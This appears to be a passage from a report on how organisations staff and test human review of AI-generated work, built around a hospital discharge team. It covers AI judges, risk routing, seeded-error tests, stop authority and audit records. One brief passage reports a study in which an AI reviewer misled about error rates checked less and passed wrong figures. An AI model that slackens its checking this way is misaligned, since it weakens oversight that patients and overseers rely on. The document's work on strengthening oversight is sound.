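With up to about six reviewers, people are the bottleneck and should see only outputs the judges have passed. This screening lets five reviewers finish as many tasks as 6.5 reviewers could without it.

Between about 6.2 and 7.2 reviewers, the judges are fully busy as well, so some outputs go straight to people.

Above 7.2 reviewers, the AI workers have no spare capacity. When a judge rejects a correct output, the rework takes the place of a new task, so the team should screen less, even though this leaves some judges idle.

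Ten or more reviewers can read everything the AI workers produce. Screening as much as possible would cut finished tasks from 70 to 64.

Which tasks the judges should screen first also depends on whether reviewers or AI workers are scarce. Lin and Zhang compare a strict judge with a lenient one that handles a different type of task. About 95% of the outputs that the strict judge passes are correct, compared with 85% for the lenient judge, but 28% of the strict judge's rejections are mistakes, compared with 16% for the lenient one. Screening capacity should go first to the strict judge's tasks if reviewers are scarce, and to the lenient judge's tasks if AI workers are scarce.

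### What a judge would do for the discharge team

Screening would save the discharge team less than these figures suggest. In Lin and Zhang's model, a person who finds an error sends the output back, so the time spent reading it produces no finished task. The discharge team's reviewers instead correct the document themselves. They would still have to read 60 documents an hour, so the judge would mainly reduce rework.

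Suppose the judge has the same error rates as in the numerical case, and 10% of drafts contain errors. The AI system would have to write about 72 drafts an hour for 60 to pass the judge. About 2.4% of those 60 would contain errors, so the rework load would fall from 1.2 to 0.3 and the total load from 9.2 to 8.3. The team would need eleven reviewers instead of twelve. With ten reviewers, the average wait would fall from 8.4 minutes to 2.3, but about four documents an hour would still miss the limit.

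These figures may be too optimistic, because a judge may make the same mistakes as the system it checks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns about such shared errors, and *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows how common they can be. Yorke used eight setups of GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 topics, then compared the results with labels from human coders. For 191 questions, all eight setups chose the same topic and the human coders had chosen a different one. The setups all used one older model, so a judge built on a different model might share fewer errors. Even so, agreement between AI systems is weak evidence that an answer is right.

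Lin and Zhang also assume that reviewers never make mistakes, so their model can't show whether people become less careful once a judge has removed most of the errors.

### Reviewing only the risky outputs

The hospital could also let some documents through unread. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends automatic rules for low-risk, reversible actions and human review for actions that are high-impact, irreversible, new or uncertain.

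Suppose a quarter of patients go home without any change to their medicines, and the hospital releases their documents without review. The load falls from 9.2 to 6.9. Ten reviewers can handle that while keeping fewer than one document an hour over the limit. But 15 documents an hour go out without review. Even if only 5% of them contain errors, half the usual rate, the hospital will send out six documents with errors in every eight-hour shift.

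The hospital has to keep reading some of these documents to know whether 5% is right. Reading a random tenth of them would add about 0.2 to the load. Without such a sample, the error rate could double unnoticed until patients complained.

If an AI system calculates the risk, small technical choices can change how much work reaches people. In all eight setups, Yorke referred an output to a person if its confidence score was below 0.99. The share referred ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%, although the setups were about equally accurate, at 68% to 70%. At 60 documents an hour, the workload would range from about one review every two hours to about 25 an hour.

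Part of this spread probably came from how the software extracted the scores, since in some setups it may have read the score before the model reached its final answer. No actual reviewers took part, so the study doesn't show how many errors they would have caught. But the result is reason enough to remeasure the referral rate after every change to the model or prompt.

Sending reviewers only the outputs on which several setups disagree would also be unsafe. The eight setups disagreed on about a quarter of the questions. Reviewers who saw only those would have missed the 191 questions on which all eight agreed with each other but not with the human coders.

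### Adjusting the threshold when reviewers are busy

Deferral means passing a decision from an AI system to a person. Lin and Zhang cite *Learning to defer in congested systems* by Lykouris and Weng (2024) as an example of applying queueing theory to deferral. Congestion matters because each deferred item delays the others in the queue.

A team with five hours of reviewer time can read 50 documents at six minutes each. If each document has a 2% chance of containing an error, the reviewers can expect to find at most one error. If the chance is 20%, they can expect to find at most ten. A reviewer with nothing else to do should read the 2% documents, but one with a long queue should start with the 20% documents, so no fixed threshold for the chance of error suits both situations.

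A rising threshold can hide a shortage, so the team should record the threshold along with the waiting times and set a maximum for it that holds however long the queue gets. The team should also consider how much harm an error could cause, and review an output with a 2% chance of a wrong blood thinner dose before one with a 20% chance of a misspelt street name.

### When a low-risk output feeds a high-risk one

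Risk routing is especially dangerous when reviews depend on each other. The summary of a patient's stay might look low-risk because nobody acts on it immediately. If reviewers stopped reading summaries, the team would save 12 × 7 = 84 minutes of reading and switching every hour, equivalent to the full-time work of 1.4 reviewers.

But the team settles the diagnosis in the summary, and the referral repeats it. If the diagnosis is wrong, the referral may send the patient to the wrong specialist. A reviewer who checks the referral against the summary won't catch the error, because the two match. The hospital has then removed the only check on the diagnosis, even though the high-risk referral depends on it.

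A safer rule is to give each output at least the risk level of anything that depends on it. The planner can do this by starting from the documents on the dependency map that could do the most harm and following the links back to where their facts come from. For the discharge team, this leaves hardly any low-risk documents, because the medication list, the summary and the follow-up plan all feed others. The hospital would do better to sort patients rather than documents by risk, as in the example of patients whose medicines haven't changed.

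### Limiting what the AI system produces

Two proposals from August 2026 would slow the rate at which work reaches reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* proposes a fixed limit on review time, such as 100 hours a week for a whole institution. Unfinished work carries over to the next week, so reviewers don't have to rush.

This limit protects the reviewers' time, but the backlog still grows if more than 100 hours of work arrive each week. The institution therefore also has to limit what enters the queue. *Flow-by-Flow* suggests giving each submitter an allowance and making anyone who exceeds it spend their own time waiting before each extra submission. Software would estimate the review work each submission needs from features it can count, such as pages and references, without judging the content.

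A simulation in *Flow-by-Flow* suggests that this would delay overload by a median of three years compared with only expanding review capacity. The input ranges are assumptions, and the advantage disappears in most runs if the effect on review work fades within about six years. Such limits can also meet resistance. The US patent office adopted a rule in 2007 limiting applicants to 25 claims as of right, but rescinded it in 2009 after a court challenge.

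The limits on review load in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* apply inside one organisation. If the load exceeds them, the organisation has to slow the system down, pause low-priority AI agents or add reviewers. These limits are easier to introduce because the organisation controls its own agents. But it should check the dependency map before pausing an agent. Pausing the agent that writes follow-up plans would also delay the patient letters, which need the appointment dates. When the agent restarts, its delayed work could reach reviewers all at once.

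The main objection to caps is that they delay useful work. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that a right to submit something doesn't include a right to have it processed immediately, and that an overloaded institution already rations its attention through delays and careless reviews. This is a good reply for patent applications, because the proposal would protect each applicant's filing date, but it is weaker for patients waiting to go home.

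With ten reviewers, the discharge team could meet its waiting standard for nine patients an hour. The other three each hour, or 24 over an eight-hour shift, would have to wait, or ward staff would have to write their documents by hand. Selective review would instead send 24 patients home per shift with unread documents. The hospital has to decide whether that is worse than the delays or the extra work for ward staff.

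The hospital can reduce AI output without delaying anyone if it stops producing documents that no one uses and stops using AI for documents that take longer to check than to write. Bartolucci and Vivo show in *Queue & AI* that AI relieves an overloaded team only if review and expected later repairs take less human time than doing the work by hand. If a doctor can write a simple referral in eight minutes, it makes little sense to have AI draft one that takes 9.2 minutes to review. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* likewise allows for teams that do best with fewer agents than they could supervise, because this frees developers for other work.

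### Moving routine checks into software

Software teams have also changed what people need to check. For *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five practitioners who work with AI coding tools. One estimated that reviewing AI-written code by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it.

These teams used what Stolze and Strässle call layered supervision. Before the AI system starts, developers write down the design and the rules it should follow. Automatic tests then block code that breaks those rules. People focus on what the tests can't judge, such as whether the design suits the rest of the software. When reviewers keep finding the same problem, the team can add an automatic test for it.

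The discharge team could have a program compare medicines, doses and dates across each patient's documents. If this replaced all manual cross-checks, the load would fall from 9.2 to 8.2 and eleven reviewers would be enough. The real saving would be smaller, because a program can check whether two doses match but not whether the dose suits the patient. Stolze and Strässle describe a similar problem, "false correctness", in which code looks right and works, but nobody can explain it or fit it into the wider design.

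Layers also take work to build. One interviewee said two thirds of the time went into refining specifications, and a staffing estimate should include those hours. Teams still need enough reviewers when they use automatic checks. In one project, AI-written changes accumulated for months without enough people to review them, and the team had to discard a substantial feature and rebuild it.

This evidence comes from five interviews, one with a developer who later became a co-author. Stolze and Strässle didn't measure how many review hours the layers saved, so a team should run its own comparison before reducing its staff.

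### Checking only the end of a chain

A team can save more time by letting AI complete several steps before anyone checks the result. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models this for work in which every step is necessary. In its example, a data scientist defines a question, finds data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents it. AI could do the three middle steps in one chain, and the data scientist would check only the report. This check takes the same effort however many steps the AI has done, but each extra step makes the report less likely to be right.

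Suppose AI gets each of the three steps right 90% of the time, a check takes ten minutes, and AI repeats whatever fails:

- checking every step takes 3 × 10 / 0.9 ≈ 33 minutes per report
- checking only the report takes 10 / 0.9³ ≈ 14 minutes.

In this example, the single check saves time as long as AI gets each step right more than about 58% of the time. But some steps may be harder than others, and Peyman Shahidi, one of the researchers who developed the model, warns in Burnham's *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs* that one very hard step can undermine the whole chain.

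The calculation also assumes that the final check reveals errors from every step, which it often won't. For example, a report might be clear and consistent even if the AI system left out half of the data. With the same 90% success rates, about 19% of reports would contain an error from finding or analysing the data. If the final check caught half of those reports and every drafting error, about one in ten approved reports would still be wrong.

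For the discharge team, a chain might extract the medicines from the patient's record, draft the medication list and then write the letter. If the AI system misses a drug in the record, neither the list nor the letter will mention it, and a reviewer who reads only the letter has no reason to look for it. The team should therefore keep checking the medication list against the record, even if it drops later checks. Dropping checks differs from giving a whole case to one reviewer, who still reads all five documents.

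Demirer and colleagues also find that steps done by AI tend to occur next to each other in real workflows, as their model predicts. This suggests that firms already use AI in chains, but it doesn't show that checks at the end catch enough errors.

### Matching the option to the problem

The discharge team may be able to manage with ten reviewers if it uses both the AI judge and the comparison program. If both worked as well as assumed above, the load would fall to 7.3, and ten reviewers could meet the waiting standard without leaving documents unread. If each saved only half as much work, the load would be about 8.2 and the team would need an eleventh reviewer. The hospital should therefore test both tools while people still check everything, and limit the number of patients in the meantime.

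Other teams can start by asking what they are short of, how much harm a mistake could do, and whether someone could still undo it after the usual wait for a reviewer.

| Bottleneck | Little harm and easy to undo | Serious harm, but people can undo it in time | Serious harm that nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few reviewers | Review a random sample | Screen with an AI judge and review the riskiest cases first | Add reviewers and hold everything until someone has reviewed it |
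| Too few people in one role | Let trained colleagues review with a checklist | Send the specialists only the outputs that need them, plus whatever feeds those outputs | Hire or train specialists, and hold outputs until one approves |
| Too little AI capacity | Skip the AI judge | Use a judge that rejects few correct outputs | Keep full human review and write urgent items by hand |
| Output grows faster than the team | Replace routine reviews with automatic checks | Pause low-priority agents and limit each submitter | Cap output at what people can review fully |

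## Testing whether reviewers still catch errors

These options can all shorten the queue, but so can careless reading. Suppose the hospital has only ten reviewers on duty and they quietly stop checking each patient's documents against one another. The load falls from 9.2 to 8.2, and the average wait drops from 8.4 minutes to 2.1. A manager who saw only the waiting times would conclude that ten reviewers were enough.

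### Why busy reviewers check less

In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the risk of error at which a reviewer starts checking a draft is:

threshold = cost of reviewer time / (review effectiveness × cost of an escaped error)

A longer queue makes reviewer time more costly, which is why the threshold rose from about 11% to 33% in the earlier example.

Congestion also affects the drafts she does read, because she stops once the remaining chance of an error falls to the threshold. With the example's figures and an hour as the model's time unit, a draft with a 50% chance of error would get about 47 minutes of review at the lower threshold and 13 minutes at the higher one. It would be logged as reviewed in either case, but after the shorter review it would still have a 33% chance of being wrong.

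The formula describes a perfectly rational reviewer, and real people in experiments fit it less neatly. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. In each round, half of the images had a time limit.

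The AI system improved the experts' performance overall, but about 7% of the time a wrong suggestion led them to abandon a correct estimate. The time limit didn't make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. Rosbach and colleagues also cite earlier studies that disagree about whether people under time pressure rely more or less on automation. Their own experiment used single images and had no queue, so it can't show how much a backlog would affect a team that checks linked documents.

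Effort matters as well as time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work. If the same is true of discharge documents, a reviewer may hesitate to correct a medication list when she knows the correction will reopen the letter and the summary.

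Reviewers may also check less because they think the AI system is better than it is. Lijo (2026) tested this in *Counting the Bandages* with an AI reviewer that checked short briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings. When told that the drafts' error rate was a tenth of the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment didn't test people, but it is a good reason to test reviewers again after an announcement that the AI system has improved.

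### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed workplace evidence comes from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it makes the change part of the product.

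The company got there in ten months. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times the baseline. Review changed too:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |
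| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times the baseline, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Combining these figures gives roughly nine times as many pull requests without any human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers seem to have kept doing the same amount of visible checking and handled the extra work with quick approvals.

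Reviewers can read a change carefully and still approve it without a comment, and they didn't approve AI-written code automatically. AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging than similar changes by the same developer in the same month.

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. I think that is fair, but these results don't show that the company could safely review less.

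### What revert rates miss

A revert happens only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to a change and decides to undo that change. Revert counts therefore miss errors that nobody has noticed and errors that a developer repairs with new code. The bug-fix check used by He and colleagues would catch some of these repairs, but only if the same developer made them within two weeks. They warn that their measures can miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

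A steady rate can also hide a growing number of failures. If a team makes 100 changes a month and reverts two, its revert rate is 2%. If it makes 200 changes and reverts four, the rate is still 2%, but its users have experienced twice as many failures.

For the discharge team, the equivalent of a revert is a document that a ward or pharmacy sends back. If a patient unknowingly takes the wrong dose, there is no such record. *Flow-by-Flow* makes the same point with a formula. If V outputs each contain an error with probability p, and reviewers catch a share d of the errors, the institution sees Vpd errors and misses Vp(1 − d).

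Suppose six of the 60 documents each hour contain an error. Reviewers who catch 90% of them make 5.4 corrections an hour and miss 0.6 errors. If they start to rush and catch only 60%, they make 3.6 corrections and miss 2.4 errors. The correction rate falls by a third, which looks like an improvement in the AI system, but four times as many errors reach patients.

Counts of reviews and comments are weak evidence of whether reviewers catch errors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that human reviewers were writing fewer comments per thousand lines, which may mean that they were paying less attention. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents had no recorded review, but people may have read some of them without recording it. To find out whether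 reviewers catch errors, a team has to give them work that contains known errors.

### Planting errors before launch

A seeded error is a known mistake that a tester places among the outputs. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes measuring the share of seeded errors that AI monitors and people both miss. It reports that nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review AI agents' work at frontier AI companies.

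Results from other fields vary too much to apply to reviewers of AI outputs. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), peer reviewers found only a quarter to a third of planted errors in controlled trials, and training helped little. In healthcare, *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, which would mean removing nearly nine in ten.

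The discharge team should plant at least four kinds of error:

1. A mistake in one document, such as a dose of 50 mg where the patient's record has 5 mg.
2. An omission, such as a drug that is in the record but missing from the medication list.
3. A contradiction between documents, such as a letter and a follow-up plan with different appointment dates. Each document should look right on its own.
4. An error that all five documents share, such as a diagnosis that belongs to another patient.

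Omissions need special attention because reviewers have to notice something that isn't there. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI review systems. Together, the systems found 93 of the errors, and the seven they missed were all omissions.

The team should use invented patients in the test documents so that no planted error can affect a real patient. The software should block these documents from leaving the review system, and someone outside the team should keep the list of planted errors. Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not when.

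The test also needs realistic pressure. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends taking some past cases, establishing the right answers with plenty of time, and comparing them with what reviewers catch at their normal workload. The hospital should also test at peak load, when reviewers would be most tempted to skim. In an hour with 80 documents instead of 60, the load would be about 12.3, so even twelve reviewers would fall behind.

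The pattern of misses can show what to fix:

| Result | Likely problem | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch errors at normal load but not at peak | Too little time | More reviewers or fewer arrivals at peak |
| They catch mistakes in single documents but miss contradictions | Nobody compares the documents | One reviewer per patient, or a comparison program |
| They miss omissions and shared errors | Nobody checks the record | A checklist that starts from the record |
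| They miss all kinds of error at any load | Too little training or time per document | Training, then longer reviews |

A single overall score would hide these differences. If reviewers caught 28 of 30 mistakes in single documents (93%) but only 12 of 30 contradictions (40%), the combined score would be 67%.

### How many planted errors are enough

Small tests give imprecise estimates of the catch rate. If reviewers catch 27 of 30 planted errors, the measured rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 74% to 97%, so reviewers could be missing one error in four. If they catch 270 of 300, the interval narrows to 86% to 93%.

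Comparing reviewers at normal and peak load requires even more errors. Suppose reviewers catch 27 of 30 errors at normal load and 21 of 30 at peak. If load made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in ten. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 70%, the team would need about 60 errors in each condition. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% would take about 200 in each.

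Reviewing 120 invented patients with one error each would take 92 hours at 46 minutes per patient, which is nearly a full eight-hour shift for each of the twelve reviewers. The uncertainty is also larger than these calculations suggest if a few people did most of the reviews, because one careless reviewer can produce many of the misses.

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. Litvak warns that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with the errors in real papers. The discharge team can reduce this problem by planting copies of mistakes that wards and pharmacies have reported, and by having a second team re-read a random sample of approved documents.

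Re-reading takes a long time when errors are rare. Lijo calculates that reviewers would have to check 352 drafts without finding a single error to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 0.85%. If the hospital released 15 documents an hour unread and checked a tenth of them, reaching 352 would take about 29 eight-hour shifts.

### Testing after launch

After launch, three invented patients per shift would give 60 results in 20 shifts and add about 0.3 to the load. With twelve reviewers, the number of documents over the ten-minute limit would rise from fewer than one an hour to about 1.4. The planner should include the tests in the load before deciding between twelve and thirteen reviewers.

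Between tests, the team can watch five signals, but each can mislead:

| Signal | What looks reassuring | What may really be happening |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the oldest item | Nothing waits long | Reviewers are skimming to keep up |
| Time per review | Reviews get faster | Reviewers are skipping cross-checks, or the documents are easier |
| Corrections | Fewer documents need them | Reviewers notice fewer errors |
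| Reopened cases | Fewer cases come back | Nobody traces a correction to the other documents |
| Seeded errors caught | The catch rate stays high | The planted errors are too easy, or reviewers recognise the invented patients |

The signals are more useful together. If the queue stays short while review times and corrections both fall, the AI system may have improved, but reviewers may also be missing more errors, so the team should run a larger seeded test. If the queue grows while review times and the catch rate hold steady, the reviewers are probably keeping their standards and need help with the volume.

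Lijo's break-even figure is the time saved divided by the number of extra errors that get through. If skipping cross-checks saves five minutes per patient and lets through one more error for every 20 patients, it saves time overall only if the average error takes less than 100 minutes to fix. This counts only staff time, and no amount of saved time can justify an error that harms a patient.

### Who may stop the system

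Someone on every shift needs the authority to act on these signals. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that reviewers be able to stop an AI agent, withdraw its access to tools, pause a workflow, undo actions that haven't taken effect yet, or switch to manual work. Without these powers, reviewers can't do much about a system that keeps producing bad outputs.

For the discharge team, the named person could be the experienced reviewer who takes calls from the wards. It shouldn't be a manager whose performance depends on how quickly patients leave. Any reviewer should be able to hold a single document, while the named person can stop all AI drafting and ask the wards to write urgent documents by hand.

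The hospital should agree on the triggers and the limits on reviewers' load in advance. A missed error in a blood thinner dose might stop the drafting of medication lists immediately. For less serious errors, such as a wrong appointment date, one miss shouldn't be enough, because even a team that catches 90% of errors will miss some. The trigger could instead be a catch rate that stays below the standard over 60 tests.

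### Reporting reliability together with review work

A catch rate means little unless the reader knows how much work people reviewed to achieve it. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues propose reporting the two together in *READY or Not* (2026). Their framework, READY, produces a "deployment profile" that gives the combined reliability of the people and the AI system, the share of work that people review, and the cost. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which sells AI data and evaluation services.

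The test used 750 clinical audit questions, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Sixteen AI systems answered each question and stated their confidence, and a rule sent the least confident answers to a person. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a target of 76% accuracy, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's answers but only 29.6% of the second's, because the second system's stated confidence better predicted its mistakes.

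The basic formula is:

reliability = share accepted unread × share of those that are right + share reviewed × share of those that end up right

READY uses half the cases to choose the rule and the other half to test it. A system qualifies only if the lower end of the confidence interval meets the target, so 27 out of 30 would not be enough to claim 90%.

The study's weak point is that no clinician reviewed the answers. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that people would get 90% of the reviewed cases right, and they also report the lowest success rate at which each system would still qualify. A hospital can replace the 90% figure with the results of its own seeded tests.

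Take the earlier option of releasing documents unread for the quarter of patients whose medicines haven't changed. Suppose 5% of those documents contain errors, compared with 10% of the rest. In an eight-hour shift with 480 documents, this many would still be wrong when they left the team:

| Policy | Load | Reviewers catch 90% | Reviewers catch 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 9.2 | 4 wrong documents | 17 wrong documents |
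| Skip the low-risk quarter | 6.9 | 10 wrong documents | 20 wrong documents |

If the hospital has twelve reviewers, it should review everything. But if it has only ten, and reviewing everything makes them rush so much that they catch only 60% of errors, they would let through more errors than if they read three quarters of the documents properly. The 60% is invented, so the hospital would need to measure how many errors its reviewers catch at both loads before relying on this comparison.

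Documents from the same patient aren't independent evidence, because one wrong record can cause errors in all five. READY therefore treats the patient as the unit when it calculates the confidence interval. It also requires a new evaluation after a material change to the AI system, its tools or the kind of cases it handles. If only the reliability target or the cost of review changes, the team can recalculate from the existing results.

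### What the EU AI Act requires

Two articles of the EU's AI Act deal with human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Article 14 mainly covers how providers design these systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The system must also help them stay aware that they may tend to rely too much on its output.

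Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep any logs they control for at least six months.

Neither article sets a staffing ratio, a maximum caseload or a minimum time per review. The only headcount they specify is the two people who must confirm certain biometric matches, as described earlier, so an organisation has to justify its own number. A hospital whose reviewers catch most errors at normal load but few at peak load would struggle to argue that it gives those reviewers the necessary support.

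These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The hospital would first have to establish whether its drafting system counts as high-risk.

### What to keep for an auditor

A staffing file should let an outsider repeat the calculation and see whether the hospital followed it. For the discharge team, it would contain:

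- the load calculation, with the source, date and sample size of each input, and a note of which inputs are assumptions
- the dependency map, and the versions of the AI model, prompts and templates in use
- the standards for waiting times and missed errors, and the reasons for choosing them
- the planned roster and the number of reviewers who were actually at work each hour
- the results of every seeded test as counts, separated by type of error and load
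- every occasion when somebody stopped the system or decided not to, with the reason
- the changes that require a new calculation, such as a model update or a rise in patients.

Yorke adds that organisations should record who justifies the assessment, who can check it and what triggers action. At the hospital, the person who justifies the number of reviewers shouldn't be the only one who checks it.

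The file also needs records of individual outputs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which is about AI companies' own research, suggests recording whether a person reviewed an output, what kind of review it was and how much AI helped with it. For each defect, the company would record how serious it was and how long it took to find. These records would distinguish a discharge error that a reviewer finds in five minutes from one that a pharmacy finds after five days.

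An auditor can check the records by asking reviewers to reconstruct a few finished cases chosen at random, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends as a test of the review process. Reviewers explain what happened, what evidence they used and where somebody could have intervened, while the auditor measures their accuracy and how long they take. A complete set of signatures gives little assurance if nobody can explain why the team approved a medication list that contradicts the patient's record.
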